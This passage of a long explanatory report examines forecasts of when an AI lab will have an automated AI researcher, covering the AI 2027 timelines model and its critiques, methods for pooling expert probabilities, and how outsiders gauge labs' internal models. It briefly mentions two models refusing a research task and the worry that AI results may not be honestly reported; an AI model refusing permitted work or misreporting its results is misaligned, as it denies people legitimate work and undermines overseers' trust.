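Lifland and Jurkovic then estimated how many months of progress, at 2024's pace, would separate an AI that saturates RE-Bench from a superhuman coder. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025) expected the superhuman coder to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

| Missing ability | What the AI must do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
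| Longer projects | Month-long jobs, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | The same in files totalling 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Weak feedback | The same from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | The lab's actual projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
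| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians, in months | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

In one run with Lifland's medians, RE-Bench is saturated in autumn 2026. The AI can then do tasks of about 2.7 hours at 80% success, and it needs to reach about 90 hours. That takes five doublings of three months each, or 15 months. The simulation raises this to 18 months to allow for other growth curves. The remaining gaps bring the total to 42.5 months, which would end in spring 2030 if progress never sped up.

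But AI help makes algorithmic progress 17% faster at the start of this period and 8.5 times as fast at the end. The formula in the original code therefore shortens the 42.5 months to about 22. Subtracting a month for the lab's head start puts the arrival of the superhuman coder in summer 2028.

The simulation's median was December 2028, somewhat later than the date from this single run. A gap with a median of six months might take four years but can't take less than zero, so adding several such gaps together moves the overall median later.

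Lifland's estimate of six months for weak feedback is a good example of where these numbers came from. He guessed that taking away RE-Bench's repeated attempts would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. He thought this change covered only 5% to 50% of the distance to work that is very hard to judge, so he multiplied by 2 to 10. He also expected an AI that could already handle huge coding projects to have covered most of that distance, so he multiplied again by 10% to 50%. He had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, combine the ranges into one of 0.8 to 45 months, whose geometric mean is six. None of the three guesses was unreasonable, but a sceptic could change any of them and get two years.

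FutureSearch's forecasters were slightly more optimistic than Lifland about longer projects, and about three times as pessimistic about large codebases and weak feedback. They argued that finding a bug in a large program might be harder than writing a new program, and that labs might have to create training data for projects of that size, which could be very hard. Without a score to guide it, an AI would have to work out what dozens of colleagues want, remember it, and notice when they change their minds.

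When they also considered factors outside the simulations, Jurkovic's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2028, Lifland's was 2030 and FutureSearch's was 2033. So "three times longer" is a fair claim about Jurkovic's forecast, but not about Lifland's. Six months later, FutureSearch quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that the obstacle for coding agents was "actually making it work."

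### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the forecast's code in detail and found the most damaging problem in the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, then infinitely many doublings take 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, regardless of its length in March 2025, so it passes any target by then. When one reader cut the starting horizon by a factor of 60 billion, from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

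titotal also ran the simulation backwards. It implied that AI research in early 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the help from AI was 3% to 30%. Nor did the median accelerating curve match METR's past measurements once the simulation had added these speed-ups.

The benchmarks-and-gaps method did no better. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used dates they had chosen by judgement. They also chose the curve's ceiling by hand, and when titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, the curve levelled off at roughly the scores that AI had already reached. The gap estimates were guesses about technology that did not exist, and they were not always consistent with one another. For instance, the estimate for large codebases assumed that time horizons would be doubling every three months,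 but on the forecast's own accelerating curve they would by then have been doubling every 1.2 months.

To show how little could be concluded from the data, titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted it. The fastest curve reached a superhuman coder in mid-2026, and the slowest never reached one.

The forecasters paid titotal $500 and conceded much of the critique. Their model matched past research speeds poorly, mainly because of a bug in how the code increased AI's help over time. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code had research going 3.06 times as fast, when it should have been 1.87 times. According to AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, fixing the bug pushed the median nine months later. Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already prompted changes that pushed it 18 months later, mostly because the original model had ignored the growing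 difficulty of finding improvements. Together, the fixes moved Lifland's median from the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

They kept the accelerating curve. Lifland now thought he should have given it more than 45%, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, by METR's definition, an infinite time horizon, and only accelerating growth reaches infinity in finite time. The curve also fitted past data much better after the bug fix, although AI Futures Notes calls this luck, since nobody had checked before publication.

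But the argument supports only some kind of acceleration. It does not establish the 10% per doubling or the 15-minute starting point, and the date depends heavily on both. titotal was right that a dozen data points could not settle either. The forecasters' best reply was that people have to assume some date anyway, for instance when deciding whether to spend years at law school, and that a flawed calculation is better than intuition alone. That is a fair reason to publish the forecast, but not to treat its median as a measurement.

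For mid-2025 the dispute makes no difference, since even the fastest of titotal's six curves arrives a year too late.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced the old forecast with the AI Futures Model. It still uses METR's trend to estimate when AI will be able to do all of a lab's coding, but it drops the list of gaps and goes on to forecast when AI will be able to do research. Its next milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human researchers' taste and makes all human researchers obsolete.

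In this model, research progress depends on how quickly a lab can implement experiments, how many it has the chips to run, and how much it learns from each. Automated coding only speeds up implementation, so it helps less as the lab runs short of chips. Better research judgement still helps then, because the lab learns more from each experiment. Lifland's median estimate was that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as a median one. For a lab with a fixed number of chips, replacing median judgement with the best would be like having almost four times as many chips for experiments.

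Because nobody had a long record of AI's research taste to extend, the forecasters looked at how quickly AI had passed from weak to strong human performance on other measures, and assumed that taste would improve in a similar way. This is probably the model's weakest assumption, and it affects the forecast date for a full researcher much more than the date for an automated coder.

With median inputs, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old time-horizon method with its accelerating curve and a little over three years later than the version with a constant doubling time. AI Futures Project broke down the five years roughly as follows:

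- **Less help from AI along the way (two years).** The new model allows for ideas becoming harder to find, and it expects less from AI that is only partway to a superhuman coder. The old bug accounts for half of that lower expectation.
- **Slower growth in compute and staff (one year).**
- **Limited compute for experiments (one year).** The old forecast had treated researchers' labour as the only input to better algorithms.
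- **New estimates for the inputs (one year).** These mostly concern how fast time horizons grow. At 80% success they had grown more slowly than expected.

Most of the delay thus came from correcting the forecasters' own reasoning, and only a little from disappointing AI.

The choice of curve still affected the forecast greatly. Kokotajlo's inputs gave an automated coder in 2029. With a constant doubling time, the date became 2034, or 2030 if that doubling time was four months, about the recent pace. Lifland's inputs gave late 2030, but he moved his own median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

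### The dates move back

The forecasters started updating every few months, and each update in 2026 brought the dates closer.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
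| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In April, METR's revised tests and several new models led both men to shorten their estimates of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Changing the requirement after seeing a good model is reasonable, but it shows how loosely any particular time horizon corresponds to being able to do the job.

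In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to avoid that problem in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by adding a method based on uplift, or how much faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. On those estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

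The starting value for AI uplift is uncertain. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested an uplift of 4 in April 2026, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. An earlier METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because the most enthusiastic AI users were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would move the predicted arrival of the automated coder back to spring 2030.

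A reader of the update quoted its results for Kokotajlo's inputs, using uplift alone. These put an automated coder in October 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher in November 2028, so the distance from coding to research was about a year at the median. That distance was very uncertain, with an 80% interval for the researcher from April 2027 to September 2036. The full model allows for further acceleration and gives earlier dates.

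AI Futures Project was somewhat encouraged that estimates based on time horizons, uplift and AI companies' revenue gave similar dates for an automated coder. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift calculation before settling on his inputs. Revenue is an especially indirect measure, because a company can sell more of its AI without coming much closer to replacing its engineers.

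Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used figures from METR's November study of Anthropic to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the *AI 2027* scenario did not reach until five months later. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. All of them now expected one in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed things down. Their target is harder to reach than an AI that does most of a lab's research. It requires an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

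Others changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and pointed out that small changes in an accelerating trend change the date a lot. Naam's objection that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than in tests is weaker against forecasts based on uplift, because they start from how fast engineers work in practice.

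### Is coding the main obstacle?

All these forecasts treat full automation of coding as the main step towards automated research. In 2024 David Owen of Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers, who also mostly expected AI to take over engineering work, such as writing and debugging code, before other parts of their jobs. They saw coming up with hypotheses and planning research as harder to automate.

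Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers at labs and universities in August and September 2025, just after the worked case's mid-2025 deadline, and published the results in 2026. The researchers broadly expected coding assistants to develop gradually into autonomous AI developers. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at frontier labs. Both groups were describing a future system. Seventeen of the 25 thought that companies or governments would increasingly keep the best systems for their own use, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell when a lab had an automated researcher.

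AI could also speed up coding greatly without replacing the coders. A reader of the August update argued that top engineers might work far more than 32 times as fast before any manager could do without them, since somebody still has to turn a request into a plan. The usual reply is that AI is gradually taking over the planning too, so uplift remains a decent guide to how much work is left to automate. That may be right for most of the work, but if a small part resists automation, uplift will keep looking strong until that part stops it from growing.

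Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the August update, suggested what that part might be. AI might become technically capable faster than it becomes trustworthy, so people would still have to check whether its results are honest and its conclusions sound. However, in early results from one 2026 evaluation, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on questions with checkable answers. If that also holds for open questions, the distance from coding to research may be shorter than the forecasters assumed.

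### Chips, and the speed-up so far

Compute could limit progress even if AI did all the coding. Lifland and Jurkovic took some account of this. They guessed that making researchers 50% more productive might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%, because the researchers would still have to wait for experiments. If the same relationship held for larger gains, researchers who were ten times as productive would improve algorithms 2.2 times as fast. AI progress as a whole would be only 1.6 times as fast, since they estimated that half of it comes from more compute.

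That calculation is crude, and labs could do better than it suggests. Lifland expects that a lab with vast amounts of AI labour would turn to research that needs more thought and fewer chips. Better research taste would also help. But a forecast that counts only labour will greatly overstate the speed of a lab with a million AI engineers, and correcting this error is one of the clearest improvements in the December 2025 model.

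The original forecast assumed that partial automation already speeds up progress. titotal found the assumed speed-ups too large, the authors agreed, and reducing them accounted for two of the five years they added to the forecast in December. Less than a year later, however, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, with a wide range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. The estimate surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

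This suggests that the correction went too far, at least for one lab in 2026. The old code still had a bug, but a forecast that overstates one thing can come close if it understates another. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders can't check how close the company is to running short of compute for its experiments.

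## Combining the evidence into a probability for July 2025

Base rates, expert medians and trend lines give different probabilities for mid-2025, and a forecaster has to combine them into one. The following forecasts do this as of 1 January 2024 and 31 March 2025, using only what people knew on each date. Several inputs are guesses, so the results illustrate the method and do not reconstruct what anyone believed. The resolution criteria require the system to have worked at the lab for a month by 31 July 2025, so it has to arrive by about 1 July, 18 months after the first forecast date and three months after the second.

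### January 2024: from medians to an 18-month chance

Counting past failures gave a probability between 0.4% and 10% that a lab would have an automated AI researcher within the 18 months to July 2025, and about 1% was the best supported figure. The most useful expert evidence was a dialogue published by Habryka, then two months old, in which Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave median waits of 4, 13 and 40 years, respectively, for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs.

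To get the chance of an early arrival from a median, you also have to choose the shape of the curve around it. A lognormal curve is a common choice for waiting times. It gives waits of less than half the median the same probability as waits of more than twice the median, and it has a long tail of late dates. About two-thirds of the probability lies within a factor of e^σ of the median, where σ is the spread. With σ = 0.8, Kokotajlo's four years becomes a range of 1.8 to 8.9 years. The chance of arrival within 18 months is:

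Φ(ln(1.5/*m*)/σ)

Here *m* is the median in years, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For Kokotajlo, ln(1.5/4) is −0.98. Dividing by 0.8 gives −1.23, and 11% of the curve lies below that.

| Forecaster | Median wait | σ | ln(1.5/*m*)/σ | Chance within 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 0.8 | −1.23 | 11% |
| Cotra | 13 years | 1.0 | −2.16 | 1.5% |
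| Erdil | 40 years | 1.2 | −2.74 | 0.3% |

The average is 4.3%, but it depends on the spreads, which are assumptions. Habryka warned that the three forecasters' own graphs were very rough, especially in the tails, and the chance of arrival by July 2025 lies entirely in the tails. Their other answers imply wider curves. Cotra gave AGI by 2027 a 20% chance and Erdil gave it 6%. If "by 2027" includes that year, these figures fit spreads of about 1.4 and 1.5, which raise their 18-month chances to 6% and 1.4% and the average to 6%. Replacing Kokotajlo's curve with the yearly probabilities he posted in early 2024 would raise the average to about 10%.

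### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Linear pooling takes the plain average of several forecasts. The main alternative, logarithmic pooling, averages the log-odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. The three experts' odds are 0.124, 0.0157 and 0.0031. Their geometric mean is 0.018, which gives a pooled probability of 1.8%, less than half the plain average.

The two methods give such different results because Kokotajlo supplies 11 of the 13 percentage points that go into the plain average, so whether Erdil said 0.3% or 0.0003% would hardly change it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes logarithmic pooling as taking low probabilities seriously.

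The right way to combine experts' probabilities depends on why the experts disagree. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) imagine a question about "Cambridge" that has a 30% chance of resolving yes if "Cambridge" means the English city and an 80% chance if it means the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the right answer is the plain average, 55%. Averaging log-odds is exactly right in other cases, such as when two sources repeat the same evidence, or when each has independent evidence but reports log-odds twice as large as that evidence justifies.

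The three experts' disagreement is more like the Cambridge case, because they had mostly seen the same facts and disagreed about which model of AI progress was right. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord also considers a mixture of their three curves a reasonable choice.

Averaging log-odds has another drawback for forecasts spread over dates. *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that the pooled probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes may not add up to 100%. In this example, the three experts' curves give pooled probabilities of 1.8% for arrival by July 2025, 24.0% for the five years after that, and 71.9% for later. These add up to 97.7%, and the missing 2.3 percentage points are more than the entire forecast for July 2025. A forecaster can rescale the probabilities to add up to 100%, but then the probability for July 2025 depends on how the later years are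 divided into periods.

A commenter on that essay defended averaging log-odds with a simulation in which each expert looked at the same developing situation at a random moment. Experts who looked later knew more and tended to give more extreme forecasts. Averaging log-odds did better because it gives extreme forecasts more influence. The commenter added that it also does better on real yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. But Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil made their forecasts in the same week, so Erdil, whose forecast was the most extreme, did not have later information. If anyone knew more, it was Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI and gave the least extreme probability. The plain average therefore seems better here, and the logarithmic pool is useful for checking how much the result depends on one person.

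The outcome can't settle which is better, because both methods called the event unlikely and it didn't happen.

### Three experts are not three independent witnesses

Multiplying the experts' odds together is a worse mistake, unless each has separate evidence and the forecaster removes the starting probability they share. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) gives an example in which two experts start from 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and separate evidence moves each to 8 to 1. Multiplying gives 64 to 1, or 98.5%, but that counts the shared 4 to 1 twice. Dividing by it once gives 16 to 1, or 94%.

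Multiplying the odds of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gives about one chance in 166,000. With three experts, the correction divides by the shared starting odds twice, so the answer depends almost entirely on the starting point. The combined probability is 0.05% if they all started from a base rate of 10%, but 27% if they started from 0.4%. The lower base rate gives a higher result because it treats Kokotajlo as having evidence that multiplies the odds by 31, and Cotra as having separate evidence that multiplies them by four.

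Neither answer is believable, because the pieces of evidence were not independent. Cotra and Kokotajlo both started from the same compute-based model, and Erdil gave even odds that it captured most of what mattered. Tammet and colleagues used simulated bets to measure how much such mistakes lose. Where averaging was correct, a bettor who averaged log-odds instead lost 0.002 bits per bet compared with the ideal bettor, while one who multiplied odds lost 0.085. Each bit lost halves a bettor's wealth relative to the ideal bettor's, so multiplying odds would halve it in about 12 bets.

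### Adjusting for the target and adding the base rate

The experts' medians are for AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, and an automated researcher should come sooner. In Kokotajlo's dated scenario, automated research came about half a year before superintelligence, which was less than three years away. If we assume, slightly more generously, that the wait for an automated researcher is a quarter shorter, the medians become 3, 9.75 and 30 years, and the chances of one within 18 months rise to 19%, 3.1% and 0.6%. The plain average of these chances is 7.7%, and their logarithmic pool is 3.5%.

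The last step is to mix this with the base rate of about 1%.

| Weight on the experts | Averaging their log-odds | Averaging their probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| A quarter | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| Half | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Three quarters | 2.9% | 6.0% |
| All | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Mixing in the base rate double-counts it slightly, because Kokotajlo's forecast already reflects it. He said he had compared about half a dozen forecasting models in 2020, including Davidson's kind of prior, and still gave the models he didn't favor some weight, "but not much". But three forecasters who had spent hundreds of hours on AI timelines are not a random sample of informed opinion, so it is reasonable to give the base rate considerably more weight than Kokotajlo did.

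The weights within the expert group matter just as much. Giving Kokotajlo half the weight and the others a quarter each raises the experts' average from 7.7% to 10.6%. Giving him a tenth and splitting the rest equally lowers it to 3.6%.

Some direct evidence favoured the lower figures. Cotra mentioned that AI agents "fell over" on chores such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and Erdil had seen reports that GPT-4 couldn't play noughts and crosses. A forecaster could reasonably have chosen about 3%, or anything from 2% to 6%. Using the 10% base rate at half weight would give 8.8%, but that base rate came from treating deep learning as a venture nobody knew anything about.

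### March 2025: three months to go

Fifteen months then passed without an automated researcher. Removing those months from the adjusted curves and the base rate, with equal weights, leaves a probability of about 1.3% for the last three months, before the forecaster considers any new evidence.

The main new evidence was METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Even if this time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow only from about an hour to 1.7 hours by July, far short of a working month. A lab could therefore have an automated researcher by July only through a few unusual routes.

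A lab might have had a much better model than the public knew about. With horizons doubling every four months, it would have had to be about 27 months ahead of public models to reach a month-long horizon by July. Labs compete to sell their best models, and because they hire one another's staff, such a lead would have been very hard to hide from rivals. Even a probability of 0.1% seems too high.

**A sudden jump** could also produce an automated researcher by July. Suppose an advance big enough to break the trend comes about once a decade, which gives a 2.5% chance of one in any three months. It would also have to multiply the horizon by about 100 and be in daily use at a lab by July. If one such advance in 20 would do that, this route adds another 0.1%.

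Perhaps a lower bar than a month-long horizon would be enough. For each of three bars, the table shows how quickly the horizon would have had to double from one hour, or how far ahead a lab would have had to be at the four-month pace. The last column combines a guess about hidden leads with one about jumps.

| Horizon needed | Doubling time needed | Lead needed | Chance of reaching it by 1 July |
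|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 12 days | 27 months | 0.2% |
| Working week (40 hours) | 17 days | 18 months | 1.5% |
| Working day (8 hours) | 30 days | 9 months | 6% |

The 6% for a working day is the sum of 5% for a nine-month lead and about 1% for a jump. But to do most of a lab's research, an AI that completes half of its day-long tasks would also have to choose experiments and keep a project going for weeks. If there was a 5% chance that such an AI could do this, the lower bar contributes 5% of 6%, or 0.3%.

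The three routes have a combined probability of 0.5%. Adding 0.2% for unforeseen routes gives 0.7%, about half the probability left after considering only the calendar.

The total stays below 1% unless the forecaster gives more than about a 10% chance that a horizon of one working day is enough. Even a forecaster certain of that should have given a total of only 6%. The total also depends on the guess about jumps. It is 1.4% if three in ten trend-breaking advances, instead of one in 20, would produce an automated researcher.

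### Multiplying steps and adding routes

The January forecast could have gone wrong in another way. A sceptic might have listed five things that had to happen by July 2025: AI that works reliably for days, has research taste, reports its results honestly, is affordable to run, and has a lab willing to let it choose experiments. At 30% each, the product is 0.24%. But each probability after the first should assume that the earlier steps have already succeeded. If AI had somehow learned to work reliably for days, progress must have been astonishing, and the other steps would be much likelier too. With 30%, 60%, 50%, 70% and 70%, the product is 4.4%, 18 times as high. (All these numbers are invented.)

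Good forecasters make this mistake too. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave at best a 50% chance for each, and arrived at 2%. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Two more stages at 50% would have left a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 75%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, which tells this story, blames three habits:

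- People don't raise the later probabilities enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded.
- They overlook ways of skipping a stage. (Trump won enough delegates to avoid the contested convention in Silver's sixth.)
- They prefer moderate probabilities, so anyone can push the answer towards zero by listing more stages.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplies the probabilities of ten steps to get 0.4%. This is equivalent to giving each step 58%, which sounds moderate. At 75% per step, the result would be 5.6%, and at 90% it would be 35%. The steps may also overlap. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, noted that the 60% for developing the necessary algorithms already seemed to account for the risk of complicated projects going wrong, while later steps lowered the probability again for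 similar reasons.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid arithmetic, and the March forecast relies on it for two of its routes. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the essay on Silver, therefore goes too far when he calls the whole approach "a doomed methodology". The method is safest with two or three steps, because a reader can then change each number and see how the result changes.

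*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, which is adding up the probabilities of many routes when each is slightly overestimated. Ten routes at 0.5% would have put the March forecast at 5%, and people can't easily tell 0.5% from 0.1% by intuition. Routes can also overlap, since a sudden jump may be what gave a lab its hidden lead. The combined probability therefore lies between that of the likeliest route and the sum of them all, which for the three routes in the March forecast is between 0.3% and 0.5%.

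### Obstacles nobody listed

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take because you imagine the steps and forget what might go wrong. Kokotajlo admitted in the dialogue that he had made this kind of mistake. He had assumed at least one lab would pursue the fastest route to AGI "with gusto", but none had done so as quickly as he expected.

He would correct a forecast by adding about three years, while Erdil would multiply the predicted wait. A forecast from earlier in the dialogue suggests how large the multiple might need to be. As Erdil understood it, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain by around 2010. If it happened in 2037 instead, the wait would be 49 years, more than twice the predicted 22.

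Doubling the three adjusted median waits cuts the experts' average probability for July 2025 from 7.7% to 1.6%, and adding three years to each cuts it to 2.1%, so the choice hardly matters for that date. It matters far more for late dates. Erdil's median wait of 30 years would become 60 if doubled, but 33 with three years added. Neither correction belongs in the January forecast, because Kokotajlo had already doubled his wait and Cotra's date already allowed for delays, so correcting again would count the same delays twice.

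A forecaster allowing for unlisted obstacles may also treat all uncertainty as a reason for later dates. Asked why doubts should favour "longer than four years" but not "longer than 20", Cotra said there were many more examples of big, difficult changes to society over 20 years than over four. That supports a later median, whereas being less sure of a given median makes both tails heavier. If Kokotajlo's median stays at four years and σ rises from 0.8 to 1.2, the chance of a wait longer than ten years goes from 13% to 22%, and the chance of arrival by July 2025 goes from 11% to 21%. A forecaster who adds probability only to the late tail has moved the whole forecast later, and should give the evidence for doing so.

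### Reading a median as a date

Kokotajlo's median was four years away, but that was not enough to rule out 2025 or to expect the system in 2027 or 2028. On the lognormal curve used for January, there is only a 25% chance that the wait is between three and five years, and a 19% chance that it is more than eight.

Forethought uses Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks to illustrate the problem. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood this forecast would summarise it as "no idea when it will happen". He considers that closer to the truth than "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

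The title of *AI 2027* has caused the same trouble. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's median had already moved later by the time the scenario came out, though the whole team still considered 2027 close to the most likely single year. Ord expects critics to treat the end of 2027 as a deadline.

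## Finding out what a lab's AI can do

It is hard to tell whether a lab had an automated AI researcher by a forecast's deadline, because the lab would use it internally first and might prefer not to talk about it. Outsiders can look at the models the lab releases afterwards, read what it discloses about its own work, and test any model they can access.

### How long labs keep a model to themselves

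Labs rarely announce when their staff start using a model, but outsiders can reconstruct parts of the timeline in a few cases. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. It published test results for o3 in December 2024 and released a version of the model in April 2025. Anthropic's research staff had Claude Mythos Preview by March 2026, when the company polled 130 of them about it, according to gentic.news. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reported that the public got its first model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, that June. OpenAI was running training experiments on its Astra models by 20 July 2026, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) puts the release of GPT-6 Astra in September.

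| Model | At the lab by | Released | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |
| o3 | December 2024 | April 2025 | 4 months |
| Claude Mythos class | March 2026 | June 2026 | 3 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | July 2026 | September 2026 | 2 months |

The gaps for o3 and Mythos are minimums, since staff probably had those models for some weeks before the first date that outsiders can document. Astra's gap is an overestimate, because OpenAI was still training the model in July. Four cases can't establish a trend, but two to seven months is a reasonable working range. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that lead means a lab's best model can handle tasks 1.5 to 4 times as long as the best public model can.

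The range lets us test whether a lab had a certain system on a certain date. If the lab releases what it has within seven months, and nobody outside can use anything about as capable seven months after that date, the lab probably didn't have the system. For 31 July 2025, the relevant models are those released by the end of February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic judged to fall short of even an entry-level researcher.

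How much this proves depends on how likely the lab would have been to release the system. If you start with a 10% chance that a lab had one, and an 80% chance that such a lab would have released something comparable in time, the lack of a release should lower the 10% to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.90), or 2.2%. If you put the chance of release at 30% instead, the 10% falls only to 7.2%, so the test provides very little evidence.

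Low release probabilities have become more realistic in 2026. That April, Anthropic was still keeping Mythos from the public because of what it could do in a cyberattack. Outsiders could get some idea of its abilities from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released and Britain's AI Security Institute found nearly as good at such attacks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The test is therefore more reliable for the whole industry than for any one lab. But governments can also take models off the market. Buntz's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (2026) reported that in late June Fable 5 was unavailable under an American export-control directive, and that OpenAI had given its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to "trusted partners".

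Labs can also weaken a model before they release it. The o3 that OpenAI released differed from the model it had shown in December, and did worse on the ARC-AGI puzzle test. Safety filters can have a similar effect. GPT-5.5 refuses suspicious hacking requests from ordinary users. That shouldn't matter for a test of research, but two of Anthropic's latest models refused one of the eight tasks in a research test described below.

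Even if a lab releases a model without weakening it, testing that model shows only part of what the lab can do. The lab can run thousands of copies at once and connect them to its own code, data and past experiments. Testing public models is also slow, because outsiders who want to know what labs have in December 2026 have to wait until July 2027. Until then, they depend heavily on what the labs disclose.

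### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026 the company announced that it had met the first goal. OpenAI defines a research intern as an AI that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

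This definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed or how much help it may have. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed needed at least one human intervention. By October, agents were completing 35% of such tasks on their own. OpenAI's claim is defensible because human interns need help too, but the company defined its own goal and judged for itself that it had met it.

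The most quoted figure from the announcement is that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. OpenAI adds up the running time of its coding agents, including those started by other agents, and counts every eight hours as a workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. A single agent running nonstop logs three workdays in 24 hours, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds. It also measures only running time, so an agent that spends all night on a bug it created adds as much to the total as one that spends the night finding a better training method. By October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May.

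OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the output. But OpenAI measured this in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and planning takes far less text than the code that follows from it. The planning share would be small even if AI made every decision. OpenAI's direct statement that people still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system is much better evidence of who makes those decisions.

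For its next report, in November, the company asked researchers where the main ideas behind its latest models had come from. Those who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas in GPT-6 Astra, but said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that a person had the main idea but it only worked well after Codex suggested a change. According to Infobae, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These accounts rely on memory, and people may forget where an idea started, especially if they want credit for it.

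Two of the survey questions in that report come close to established definitions of AI milestones:

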